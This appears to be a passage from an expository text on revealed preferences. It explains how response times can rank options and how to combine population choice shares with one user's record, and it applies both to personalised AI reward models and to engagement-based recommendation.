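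The condition avoids the mistake in the earlier example, where someone chose A 60% of the time because it looked better by 1, and B 40% of the time because it looked better by 4. This person would choose B faster. If choosing B took one second and choosing A took two, then in 100 choices, the person would make 40 within one second, all of them for B. The condition fails, so an analyst wouldn't conclude that A is better. But the condition doesn't show that B is better either, because within two seconds the person would choose A 60 times and B only 40.

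Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the condition holds whenever choices and response times come from a model with symmetric noise, including the Luce model for two options, as long as larger utility differences produce faster choices. It also holds for the drift-diffusion models that psychologists use, in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold. An analyst who believes in one of these models can therefore use the condition instead and reach the same conclusion if the model is right, while avoiding a false one if it is wrong.

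If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank two options that a person has never compared. Someone who chooses C over A slowly but C over B quickly probably finds C only slightly better than A and much better than B, so they prefer A to B. The right measure of speed is a percentile of the response times, not their average. If the person chooses C over A 80% of the time and A over C 20% of the time, the measure is the time within which they make the fastest quarter of their C choices, because 0.2/0.8 is one quarter.

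For a population, the method also requires that speed depend on utility in much the same way for supporters of A and of B. If A's supporters read faster, an analyst could mistake their speed for strong preference.

### Inferring what one user prefers

A population's choice share is a reasonable first guess about a user who resembles the people in the data, chooses from the same options, and has revealed nothing about their own tastes. With AI systems, users can't be assumed to resemble the people in the data. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to generalise from a small sample of annotators to a broader population of users.

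How fast the user's own choices should replace this guess depends on how much of the population's disagreement is lasting. If everyone chooses B with probability 0.6, a user who chooses A has revealed nothing about themselves. If tastes are fixed, one choice settles the question. In between, a good forecast is a weighted average of the population share and the user's own record. The best such average counts the population share as if it were s earlier choices by the user, where

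s = (how often one person disagrees with themselves) / (how often two people disagree − how often one person disagrees with themselves).

Suppose B has a 60% share, so two randomly chosen people disagree 48% of the time. If two answers from the same person differ 24% of the time, s is 1. After a user has chosen A three times in a row, the forecast probability that they choose B next is 0.6 × 1/(1 + 3) = 15%. If two answers from the same person differ 40% of the time, s is 5 and the same three choices reduce the forecast only to 37.5%. Data with one anonymous answer per person are enough to estimate B's share, but not s.

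The user's choices between other options can also help if the analyst knows which tastes go together. Records that link each person's answers can show how a preference for rail affects the chance that someone prefers the congestion charge to bike lanes, which the voters' choice shares couldn't show.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a way to use such records for AI. A developer collects comparisons, recording which annotator made each one, and uses them to learn a small set of scoring functions that everyone shares. Each person's preferences are represented as a weighted sum of these functions. One person's weights might be high for a function that tracks detail and low for one that tracks warmth, although in practice the functions often have no obvious meaning. For a new user, the developer only needs to estimate new weights, and Freedman cites work by Shenfeld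 and colleagues in which ten comparisons were enough to do this.

A few comparisons can be enough because the population has already supplied most of the information. The method assumes that the user's tastes are a mixture of those the functions already capture. If someone cares about a quality that earlier annotators ignored, no set of weights will represent it. Freedman also proposes keeping the functions fixed and fitting new weights as society's values change, which has the same limitation if people start to care about something new.

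Most of what companies know about a single user comes from clicks and viewing time, not from deliberate comparisons. With enough clicks, a company can forecast the next click very accurately, but the user may not prefer what they click on. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan have made this argument about online platforms. Someone may keep scrolling because they value the content or because they find it hard to stop, and engagement can look the same either way.

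Suppose a user watches A whenever it appears in their feed, but chooses B when they plan their evening in advance. Bernheim and Rangel discuss such conflicts between choices made at different times. Some people would trust the earlier choice because the user made it away from temptation, while others would trust the later one because they think people overthink a reward beforehand and properly appreciate it only in the moment. Choices alone can't settle that dispute, so by Bernheim and Rangel's definition A and B stay unranked unless the analyst has a reason to disregard one of the choices. A company that records only what people do in the feed will miss the conflict, and the user will appear to always prefer A in its data.
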